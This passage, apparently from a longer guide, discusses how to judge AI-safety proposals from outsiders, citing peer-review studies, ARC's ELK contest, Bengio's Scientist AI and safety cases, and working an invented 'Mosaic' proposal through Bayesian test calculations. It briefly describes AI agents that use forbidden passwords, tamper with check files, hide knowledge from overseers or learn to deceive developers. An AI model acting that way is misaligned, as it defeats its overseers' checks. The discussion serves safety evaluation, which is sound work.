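A low score from an alignment researcher may therefore be weak evidence about outsiders in particular. It is fairer to compare it with the scores the same researcher gives to insiders' proposals. Praise from people who work far from the subject should also count for less.

The most novel proposals also got lower scores. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by how many of a proposal's keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. Among less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score. The novelty finding is weaker than the one about expertise, because no one can assign novelty at random. Without adjustments for factors like the topic and the author's record, the penalty for high novelty was too small to distinguish from chance. Boudreau and colleagues also couldn't rule out that very novel proposals really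 are worse on average.

The evidence that famous names affect reviewers is much clearer. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) gave reviewers the same finance paper by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, a young and little-known researcher, but varied whose name appeared on it. Reviewers recommended rejection 23% of the time when they saw only Smith's name, 48% when they saw no name, and 65% when they saw only Inoua's.

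Reviewers may also be less willing to read an unknown author's paper. According to the team's conference abstract, *Association Between Author Prominence and Peer Reviewers' Willingness to Review*, 38.5% of the researchers who answered an invitation with Smith's name on it agreed to review the paper, compared with 28.5% when the invitation had Inoua's name. The experiment covered only one paper in one field. A reader who can't check every step may have some reason to trust an author with a good record, but these reviewers had the whole paper, and replacing Smith's name with Inoua's still nearly tripled the rejection rate. Readers of AI proposals could avoid much of this problem by writing down their objections before they learn who the author is.

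Journals' mistakes give some idea of how much good work such screening can miss. Siler, Lee and Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. The three journals published 62 of them, and others later published 757 more. The three journals had rejected the 14 papers that were later cited most, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers, and had published the fifteenth. Picking 62 of the 819 published papers at random would also have caught about one of the top 15. Some of the rejections may have been reasonable, since a good paper can be a poor fit for a particular journal. *What does peer review know?*, by Clancy, also concludes from several studies that reviewers' scores do predict later impact across the whole range of papers, though weakly.

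A larger study looks more reassuring. In *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, Paine and Fox (2018) asked authors about the history of 10,580 ecology papers. Only 3.8% of the rejected papers later got more citations than the median article in the journal that rejected them. But the survey left out papers that were never published, and most rejected papers came out in less prominent journals, which may itself have reduced their citations.

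The two results are also compatible, because they measure different things. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 manuscripts, ten of them outstanding, and rejects 900, including eight of the ten. Fewer than 1% of its rejections are mistakes, but it has rejected 80% of the outstanding manuscripts. In the example at the start of this section, someone who dismissed every outsider proposal would be right 99.5% of the time but would miss two thirds of the sound ideas.

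### The flood of weak proposals

Chatbots have made it much easier to write a weak proposal that looks serious. Two 2025 LessWrong posts, *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* by Justis Mills and *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* by the pseudonymous eggsyntax, addressed people who believed they had made a discovery with the help of a language model. Chatbots tend to agree with their users. Over a long conversation, a chatbot may praise an idea, supply technical vocabulary for it and develop it at length, and the user can mistake this for independent confirmation.

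The second post suggests asking a fresh model to criticize the idea, then testing a prediction that could be false. This is sensible advice, but language models make many of the same mistakes, as Kohli's panel of judges showed, so a second model's approval is weak evidence. Its objections are more useful because the author can check them.

Reading the extra proposals takes a lot of time. In the earlier example with one sound proposal in 200, a group that reads everything spends 400 days for each sound idea it finds. If chatbots triple the number of unsound proposals, that rises to about 1,200 days. The group then has to rely more on first impressions, even though a chatbot can make any proposal look polished. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, experts similarly overrated AI-written research ideas until someone carried them out.

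Still, a chatbot's involvement doesn't make a proposal wrong. AI models have proved famous conjectures, and mathematicians can accept those proofs because Lean has checked them. Most proposals for safer AI have had no such check, so a reader should ask what other checks they have had.

### Signs of a crank

Scientists who receive many strange theories have developed shortcuts for dealing with them. The mathematical physicist John Baez published a half-joking "crackpot index" in 1998 that gives points for bad signs in a physics theory. Ten years later, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson listed ten signs that a claimed mathematical breakthrough is wrong, to help readers decide whether to keep reading. Each sign can point to a real problem, but a reader who relies on it can also reject sound work.

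| Sign | What it may detect | Sound work it could reject |
|---|---|---|
| New terms without definitions (Baez) | A theory too vague to check | A neuroscientist's idea, only half translated for AI researchers |
| The author compares himself to Galileo (Baez) | Someone who treats criticism as persecution | A correct idea from an author with a grievance |
| A revolutionary theory with no testable predictions (Baez) | A claim that nothing could refute | An early theory whose consequences nobody has worked out yet |
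| The authors don't use TeX, the usual typesetting software in mathematics (Aaronson) | Unfamiliarity with the field | Good work by biologists or engineers, who often use other software |
| The claim contradicts a known impossibility result and doesn't mention it (Aaronson) | A real error | A proof that avoids the result's assumptions but doesn't explain how |
| The methods seem too weak for the problem (Aaronson) | A difficulty that the authors missed | A simple solution that experts overlooked |

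Some of these signs also turn up in the work of insiders. MIRI's secret 2018 programme, for example, gave outsiders almost no predictions to test. Baez's index gives 50 points for that, more than for the comparison with Galileo. The programme failed, which counts in the index's favour. But Aaronson warns against papers that dwell on their grand consequences, and the perceptron came with such a promise in 1958, that of a machine conscious of its own existence. A reader who applied Aaronson's sign strictly would have rejected the perceptron, the ancestor of today's leading systems.

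Signs about style have become less useful because chatbots write calmly, cite earlier work and can produce TeX, but signs about the argument still work. One of Aaronson's is that the same reasoning would also prove something much stronger, and perhaps false. The argument that right answers show right concepts has this flaw, because it would apply equally to the network with the swapped digits. A reader can notice this in a few minutes without judging the person who makes the argument.

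### A contest for an alignment problem

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded, tried to make part of alignment suitable for a contest. The problem resembled his camera example. An AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. It may know that a thief has taken the diamond and tampered with the camera, even though the picture looks normal. ARC asked for a way to train the AI to report what it knows, instead of what a person watching the video would believe. ARC called this eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

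ARC had already published a long report describing many of the approaches its researchers had considered, with a counterexample to each, so newcomers could test their ideas against known failures before submitting them. ARC offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a promising strategy and didn't require a complete solution.

ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody solved the problem. When ARC announced the results, it grouped the main ideas by approach and explained how they could still fail, which gave later newcomers a better place to start.

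About one in six proposals to the ELK contest won a prize, compared with about one in 22 at InnoCentive. But the ELK contest had a lower standard. An InnoCentive winner had to satisfy a company that needed the solution, while an ELK winner only needed an idea that made some progress. ARC could search for a counterexample to each proposal, but failing to find one didn't show that the proposal would work.

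Even so, the design solved several problems that outsiders and their readers usually have. Entrants knew exactly what ARC wanted and which ideas had already failed, they could earn something for a partial idea, and they didn't need a record in the field. ARC's readers could concentrate on one precise question instead of judging a whole programme. But the contest had no place for people who thought ARC had chosen the wrong problem, as many who propose a new paradigm do.

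### The same questions for an insider

Yoshua Bengio is very much an insider in AI research. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for his work on neural networks. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit with about $30 million in funding, to develop a design called Scientist AI, which is meant to understand the world without acting in it. One part would propose theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. A company could also use Scientist AI as a guardrail for an ordinary AI agent. It would estimate the chance that each action the agent proposed would cause harm, and block those for which the chance was too high.

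If we ignore who proposed it, Bengio's central idea looks a lot like Jeff Hawkins's plan to build an artificial neocortex that is only a map and has no drives. The objections to Hawkins's plan apply here too. A system without goals may not be capable enough, and a user can easily turn it into an agent. Bengio's guardrail also needs a definition of harm, which is one of the hardest parts of formal verification.

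Bengio and his co-authors address more of these objections than Hawkins did. They don't assume that a system will lack goals just because nobody gave it any, and they discuss how training might produce an agent by accident. They also want the system to consider several competing theories, so that it doesn't overconfidently approve an action that one plausible theory predicts will be disastrous. These are good reasons to take Scientist AI more seriously than Hawkins's version, and they would be just as good if someone unknown had proposed it.

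Bengio's reputation matters to some of the premises. He can raise money and recruit excellent researchers, so his team is more likely than most to build a working system. But his reputation is only weak evidence that the system will match ordinary agents in ability, or that companies will accept a guardrail that blocks profitable actions. ARIA's programme also had a well-known director and a large budget, but general models improved too quickly for its original plan.

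### What to ask about the person

The proposer's background should count less when the other evidence is stronger. In the first example, the starting chance that a proposal is sound was 5% for an insider and 0.5% for an outsider. If both present a result that is ten times as likely from a sound proposal as from an unsound one, the insider's chance rises to about 34% and the outsider's to about 5%, so background still matters a great deal. If the result is a thousand times as likely from a sound proposal, the chances rise to 98% and 83%, and a careful reader would take both proposals seriously.

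The calculation assumes that the result is equally trustworthy whoever presents it. That is true of a proof that a program has checked, or an experiment that an independent team has repeated. In those cases, the author's degree, employer, age, fame and years spent on the work add almost no evidence.

Other results depend on the author's honesty or judgement, and for these some facts about the author are useful. If a founder chose which of 50 demonstrations to show, it matters that the founder, insider or outsider, has investors to please. It also matters whether the person has made dated predictions before and admitted the ones that failed, as MIRI did when it pointed out that its own scoring had hidden several errors. When readers can't check the judgement behind a claim, experience with that exact kind of problem counts for more than general eminence. An expert in chip verification may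 know which assumptions about hardware tend to fail, but that experience is little help in judging whether a language model will deceive its overseers.

A recommendation is useful mainly when the recommender has examined the work. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* found suggestive evidence that a letter from someone who publishes in the new field removed about three quarters of the disadvantage that applicants from other fields faced. An outsider can get the same kind of help by persuading one alignment researcher to go through the argument and write down what they checked. Other readers can then verify those steps, and the more they confirm, the less they need to rely on the researcher's reputation.

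## Which evidence to ask for at each decision

Once readers can check a result for themselves, they learn little more from the proposer's background. How much they need to check depends on what they plan to do. Requiring proof of safety before reading would rule out new proposals, and a careful reading of a bad one wastes only two days. Relying on a bad system could kill people, so that decision requires much more evidence.

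| Decision | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Read the proposal closely | A threat model, the mechanism, an answer to the best-known objection, and a result that would refute the claim |
| Pay for a small test | A cheap prediction on which the proposal and the current approach differ |
| Fund a programme | An ablation against a baseline of equal size, a held-out test run by others, a hostile search for failures, and a comparison of safety at equal capability as the systems grow |
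| Rely on the system | A safety case |

This example uses an invented proposal, Mosaic, and invented results. Mosaic's designers, two hospital software engineers, think that AI agents break rules because developers reward them for finishing tasks, which makes any trick that finishes a task more likely. Mosaic has a few hundred small networks, each trained separately at one skill, such as reading a form or filling in a calendar. A planner puts the skills in order by imitating plans that people have written. No part of Mosaic ever gets a reward for finishing a whole task.

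### Pursuing an idea without believing it

In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory and pursuing it. Duerr and Fischer (2025) explain in *Rationally warranted promise* that acceptance depends on whether the evidence allows scientists to treat the theory as true, while pursuit depends on whether it deserves more work. Scientists can therefore pursue a theory they don't believe. Reading, testing and funding a proposal are pursuit, but relying on a system requires accepting that it is safe enough for the job.

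Reasoning that is too weak to justify accepting a claim can still justify pursuing it. A design's likeness to the brain is poor evidence that it is safe, but may be a decent reason to spend a week on the idea. In other respects, pursuing a claim can require more than accepting it. Duerr and Fischer compare the expected gain in knowledge with the resources needed to get it, an approach they take from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. A claim that is quite likely to be true may still not be worth pursuing if nobody would learn anything from the tests they have the resources to run.

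Laudan suggested that scientists pursue whichever line of research is progressing fastest. Critics have challenged this rule for decades, including von Eckardt (1990), who was thinking of the dispute over cognitive science when she wrote *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*. Duerr and Fischer point out that general relativity stagnated from about 1925 to 1955, when few physicists worked on it, and then revived strongly. Two hospital engineers will progress more slowly than a large laboratory, however good their idea is, so a funder should look at progress per person or per dollar.

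*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) argues that, even with this distinction, a scientist who wants true beliefs seems to have good reason to pursue the better-supported theory, because work on a theory that is probably false will probably produce more falsehoods. For Kitcher, pursuing the weaker theory starts to look rational only when the scientist belongs to a community that gains from having someone do it.

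### How far a field should spread its effort

Kitcher imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They agree that X-ray photographs are more likely to reveal it than guessing and building models, so they all use X-rays. They are still working on the problem because, in his story, only model-building could have solved it.

In one version of his model, a method with $n$ researchers succeeds with probability $p(1 - e^{-kn})$. Here $p$ is the chance of success with unlimited researchers, and $k$ measures how quickly extra people help. If at most one of two methods can work, a community of $N$ researchers does best when the number using the more promising method is

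$n = \frac{kN + \ln p_1 - \ln p_2}{2k}$

Suppose there are 100 researchers, $k$ is 0.05, and the current approach to alignment has a 60% chance of success with unlimited effort. If a rival approach has a 10% chance, 32 people should work on it, which raises the overall chance of success from 59.6% to 66.0%. If the rival has a 2% chance, 16 people should work on it, which raises the overall chance only to 60.2%. With fewer than about 68 researchers in total, nobody should work on the 2% rival.

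So the model supports some work on long shots, but not much. Kitcher also considers methods that achieve little until a critical mass of people work on them. With such methods, 16 people working on 16 different ideas may accomplish nothing. It makes sense to spread reading and small tests across many ideas, since one or two people can do that work, and to concentrate larger programmes on a few.

Kitcher assumes that everyone can recognise a right answer, as chemists often can. In alignment, each extra approach also adds a chance of trusting a wrong answer, so spreading effort helps only if the tests are good.

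He also shows that ambition can help spread researchers across approaches, because a scientist with fewer competitors may have a better chance of winning the prize. Ambition doesn't help in the example with the 2% rival. A researcher who stays with the crowd has a 0.6% chance of winning, while one who works alone on the rival has a 0.1% chance, so somebody has to pay people to work on the rival. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, review many ways of keeping several approaches alive and reject a number of them as impractical or unethical. They consider three promising, including coordination by funding bodies. The diversity should be temporary, because a field that never abandons poor ideas wastes its effort.

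The philosopher Kevin Zollman gives another reason to keep working on a rival approach. In his model, researchers choose between an old method and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. They test only the method they currently prefer and share results with their contacts. If the better method happens to do badly in early tests and everyone sees the results, they may all drop it, and then nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake. Groups whose members have fewer contacts learn more slowly but more often end up with the better method.

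*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's model with many more settings. Zollman's two methods had success rates of 50% and 50.1%. When the difference was somewhat larger, or there were more researchers or more data in each round, the advantage of having fewer contacts disappeared. New AI designs tend to have few researchers and small experiments, so bad luck could easily lead researchers to abandon a good one. But the remedy is a larger or repeated test, since keeping results from colleagues would slow everyone down.

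The usual historical example of Zollman's effect doesn't fit the evidence. In that example, a flawed study from 1954 led doctors to abandon the correct idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the medical literature of the preceding decade and found that researchers had already abandoned the idea. Kitcher's example of continental drift better shows the value of a stubborn minority. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force could move the continents, but a few geologists, such as Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift, which turned out to be real.

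### What to ask for before reading

Mosaic's engineers first describe it as "safe because it is modular, like the organs of the body". A busy researcher can reasonably send that description back and ask for one page covering four things.

The revised page describes the threat as an office agent that uses passwords or enters systems without permission because that is the quickest way to finish a job. The mechanism is that training never rewards Mosaic for finishing, so it never reinforces such shortcuts. The best-known objection is that harmless parts can together act like an agent with its own goals. The engineers answer that the planner only imitates people's plans and doesn't search for new ones, and admit that this will make Mosaic less inventive. They will drop the claim if Mosaic breaks rules as often as an ordinary agent that can complete the same share of tasks.

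This gives readers specific claims to challenge, though none of it shows that Mosaic works. For example, a reader could object that a planner that imitates people might learn to borrow colleagues' passwords, since people do that too.

Asking for such a page saves time. In the earlier example, one proposal in 200 was sound, and a group that spent two days reading each one needed 400 days to find a sound idea. Suppose the group instead spends 15 minutes checking each proposal for the four items and finds them in 40 of the 200. The checks take about 6 days, and reading the 40 proposals takes another 80 days. If four fifths of sound proposals include all four items, the group spends about 108 days for each sound idea it finds. Going by first impressions took only 80 days per sound idea, but it discarded half of the sound ideas instead of a fifth.

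A chatbot can produce a convincing page in seconds, so the reader should check that the result that would refute the proposal is specific and that someone could obtain it. "We would reconsider if Mosaic proved unsafe" doesn't commit the engineers to anything, because it doesn't specify what result would show that Mosaic is unsafe.

### A small test that could go either way

A prediction is useful if it is much more likely to come true when the proposal is right than when it is wrong. Nobody doubts that Mosaic can book an appointment, so a successful booking would not be evidence that it is safe. People also learn something from a good test whatever the result. Duerr and Fischer cite the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists expected to learn a great deal whether or not they found the Higgs boson.

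For Mosaic, a researcher sets 200 office tasks. Half are ordinary, and the researcher uses them to find a standard agent as capable as Mosaic. In the other half, an agent can finish only by using a password that its instructions forbid it to use. The engineers predict in writing that Mosaic will use the password in fewer than 5 of those 100 tasks, and that the standard agent will use it in at least 15. Mosaic uses it in 3 and the standard agent in 24, so Mosaic passes.

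Suppose Mosaic started with a 2% chance of being sound, and that tests like this pass 80% of sound proposals and 10% of unsound ones. The chance that Mosaic is sound is now

$\frac{0.02 \times 0.8}{0.02 \times 0.8 + 0.98 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.016}{0.114} \approx 0.14$

or about 14%. If it had failed, the chance would have dropped to about 0.5%. After a pass in another, independent test with the same error rates, it would be

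$\frac{0.14 \times 0.8}{0.14 \times 0.8 + 0.86 \times 0.1} \approx 0.57$

or about 57%. "Independent" means that an unsound proposal has only a 10% chance of passing the new test even if it has already passed the old one. That is often untrue. Suppose the new test uses programming tasks in which an agent can succeed only by tampering with a file of checks. Mosaic passes again, but none of its skills is searching through files. It may have left both the password and the checks alone because it couldn't find them.

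Suppose a flaw of this kind accounts for half of the unsound proposals that pass the password test, and they are all certain to pass the programming test too. An unsound proposal that has passed one test then has a $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.55$ chance of passing the other, and the calculation becomes

$\frac{0.14 \times 0.8}{0.14 \times 0.8 + 0.86 \times 0.55} \approx 0.19$

The programming test has raised the chance only from 14% to 19%. Even if the shared flaw accounts for just a fifth of the false passes, the chance is 32%, well short of 57%. Different people should therefore design the second test to check a different reason why the first result might be wrong.

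Small tests are worth paying for only if they could change a later decision. Suppose a full programme costs $10 million, and a sound design is worth $50 million to the funder. If the design has a 2% chance of being sound, the programme's expected value is $1 million. At 14%, it is $7 million. The funder would refuse in both cases, so a test that raises the chance from 2% to 14% would not change the decision by itself. At 57%, the expected value is about $28 million, and the funder would accept.

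Only about 2.3% of proposals would pass two independent tests, but finding them is worth about $410,000 when averaged over all the proposals tested. Two tests at $50,000 each would cost an average of about $56,000 per proposal, because most proposals would fail the first and not need the second. If the tests share the flaw that limits the chance of success to 19%, the programme is worth slightly less than it costs, and the money spent on the tests is wasted.

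More tests aren't always better. Each test in this example rejects a fifth of the sound proposals that reach it, so two independent tests reject 36% of all sound proposals and three reject 49%.

### What a programme should show

A programme needs better evidence because it costs more and others may treat the funding as an endorsement. The four things to ask for cover different ways a small test can mislead.

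An ablation shows whether the new part of a system is responsible for its results. ARC Prize found that most of one small model's success came from a refinement loop rather than the brain-inspired hierarchy. For Mosaic, the obvious alternative explanation is its short list of skills. A funder should therefore compare it with a standard agent of the same size that has the same limited tools but still gets a reward for finishing tasks.

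People outside the team should write the held-out test. Suppose they prepare 1,000 ordinary tasks and 1,000 with a forbidden shortcut. Mosaic completes 60% of the engineers' own tasks but only 45% of the outsiders' ordinary ones, so the outsiders compare it with standard agents that also complete 45%. A standard agent takes the shortcut 20% of the time with its usual tools and 8% of the time with Mosaic's limited tools. Mosaic takes it 3% of the time. Most of the improvement, 12 of the 17 points, comes from limiting the tools, which any company could do without adopting Mosaic. The other 5 points are the best evidence so far for the engineers' idea.

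Average scores can hide rare failures, so the funder also pays a hostile team for each new kind of failure it finds. The team discovers that Mosaic nearly always uses a colleague's password if the task mentions that the colleague is on holiday. The people who wrote the planner's training examples had done the same. The engineers remove those examples and retrain the planner, but the funder doesn't count the repair until the team has attacked the new version.

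A comparison at several sizes costs the most. A funder can pay for it as the first stage of the programme and hold back the rest of the money.

| Ordinary tasks that each system completes | Forbidden shortcuts: standard agent with limited tools | Forbidden shortcuts: Mosaic |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 8% | 3% |
| 60% | 10% | 4% |
| 75% | 13% | 9% |

Mosaic's advantage shrinks at the largest size. To reach that size, the engineers had to let the planner search for plans that no person had written, which removed part of the reason for expecting it to be safe. The result counts heavily against Mosaic as a safer route to general AI. Mosaic is still promising for routine office work, so the funder could fund a smaller programme for that use and agree in advance when to stop.

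### Whether unusual ideas deserve lower standards

Neglected ideas may deserve some extra help because they might fail in different ways from mainstream methods. Safeguards that fail together, like the monitors that shared a judgement, protect people little better than a single safeguard. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) therefore argues that researchers should often favour techniques that fail differently, even if they are less reliable.

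Suppose existing safeguards miss 10% of dangerous plans. A new mainstream check also misses 10% of dangerous plans overall, but it misses 80% of those the existing safeguards miss, so 8% of all dangerous plans get past both. An unusual check misses 30% of dangerous plans, but its misses are unrelated to those of the existing safeguards, so only 3% get past both.

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as an AI that learns early in training to deceive its developers. They judged that training on human ratings, AI ratings or a weaker model's answers is vulnerable to five or six of the seven. They found far fewer weaknesses in Bengio's Scientist AI and in iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems and then trains the systems on the results. But both have a high alignment tax, which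 is itself one of the seven conditions. Dung and Mai think public bodies may be better placed to fund such work than companies afraid of falling behind.

They call their analysis exploratory, and some of its entries are questionable. For instance, their summary table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. They also found only two weaknesses in representation engineering, which identifies and changes a network's internal signals for concepts such as honesty. That technique needs few resources and works on today's models, so a field can get some variety without a new paradigm.

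An unusual design may still fail in familiar ways. Mosaic's small networks learn by gradient descent and could learn the wrong concepts, as the networks in a neurosymbolic car could. To justify special treatment for Mosaic, its engineers could collect cases that existing safeguards miss and show how many Mosaic would handle correctly. A replacement design can't add a layer of protection to the systems it replaces, but it may still be valuable as a reserve if the current approach runs into a problem that nobody can fix.

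This is a good argument for accepting a lower chance of success. A funder might pay to test an idea with a 2% chance because it would fail differently, and refuse a mainstream idea with the same chance. But it doesn't justify a vaguer claim or an easier test, which would make it harder to find out whether the idea does fail differently. Looser requirements also take more of reviewers' time. In the reading example, dropping the one-page requirement would raise the time needed to find each sound idea from 108 days to 400, and most of those days would come from people who could be doing other safety research.

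A programme may also make AI more capable without making it safer, for example if a competitor copies Mosaic's separately trained skills and puts the reward for finishing tasks back in. After two independent passes, the programme in the earlier example was worth about $18 million more than it cost. Suppose there is a 43% chance that the safety claim is wrong and, if it is, a one in four chance that the programme gives everyone cheaper and more dangerous agents. If the funder estimates that harm at $200 million, the expected harm is about $22 million. This is more than the $18 million gain, so the funder should refuse.

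The funder can reduce this danger by having the engineers test the safety mechanism on weak systems first, and by agreeing with the engineers beforehand on what to publish. Outside evaluators can examine unpublished details in confidence, as METR did with Anthropic's report. Everyone else then has to trust the evaluators, so it makes more sense to keep the learning method secret than the safety results.

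### Relying on the system

A safety case is an argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for one particular use. British law and industry have long used safety cases, and the country's nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes four components: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

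One example objective from Buhl and colleagues is that a widely available AI model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Testing alone could never show this. If a system causes no such event in $T$ years of use, the yearly rate is below about $3/T$ with 95% confidence, so showing a rate below one in ten million would take 30 million years of use. The developer therefore has to explain why such an event is so unlikely.

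*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) lists four kinds of safety argument. A developer can argue that the system can't do serious harm (inability), that other measures would stop it from doing serious harm (control), or that it wouldn't do harm even if it could (trustworthiness). The developer can also rely on the judgement of other AI systems that people have reason to trust (deference). Inability is usually the easiest to support, but the argument stops holding as the system becomes more capable.

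Feakins and colleagues complain that safety cases for AI concentrate on tests shortly before release. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, not because test planes didn't crash. People with a new design have an opportunity to record from the beginning which dangers they considered and how each one changed the design, while the developer of a large neural network has much less control over what training produces.

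*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that safety methods from aviation and nuclear power don't transfer easily to AI because they rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing. But an AI system's behaviour can change with its instructions, further training or new tools. A narrow system that rarely changes fits these methods much better than a general assistant does.

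Suppose a hospital wants Mosaic to book appointments. The scope is one version of Mosaic with 40 skills and no internet access, in one hospital, for a year. The objective is that fewer than one in 10,000 of Mosaic's bookings delays an urgent patient by more than a day, which is no worse than the rate for the hospital's clerks.

The case combines two arguments. Mosaic can't delete a referral because it has no skill or permission for that, and a separate program sends every referral marked urgent to a clerk. The evidence includes the hostile team's report and 30,000 trial bookings without a serious delay. By the same rule as before, the bookings put the rate of serious delays below $3/30{,}000$, or one in 10,000, with 95% confidence.

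An independent reviewer should look for what the case leaves out. The trial used last year's referrals, so it is weak evidence of how the system would handle a new referral form or a computer failure. The program that protects urgent patients works only if a doctor has marked the referral as urgent. The hospital also needs a plan for finding out if the case is wrong. If it makes 200,000 bookings a year, a system at the limit would cause about 20 serious delays a year, so five in one month would be a good reason to return booking to the clerks while someone investigates.

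Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that safety cases can give false assurance and that there is little empirical evidence that they work, though most practitioners think they do. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that only justifies a decision somebody has already made. Independent reviews like METR's are one protection against this.

The hospital's case covers only the system it describes. If the hospital later lets Mosaic read and answer patients' emails, strangers will be able to send it instructions, and neither the trial bookings nor the list of 40 skills will show that Mosaic is safe.
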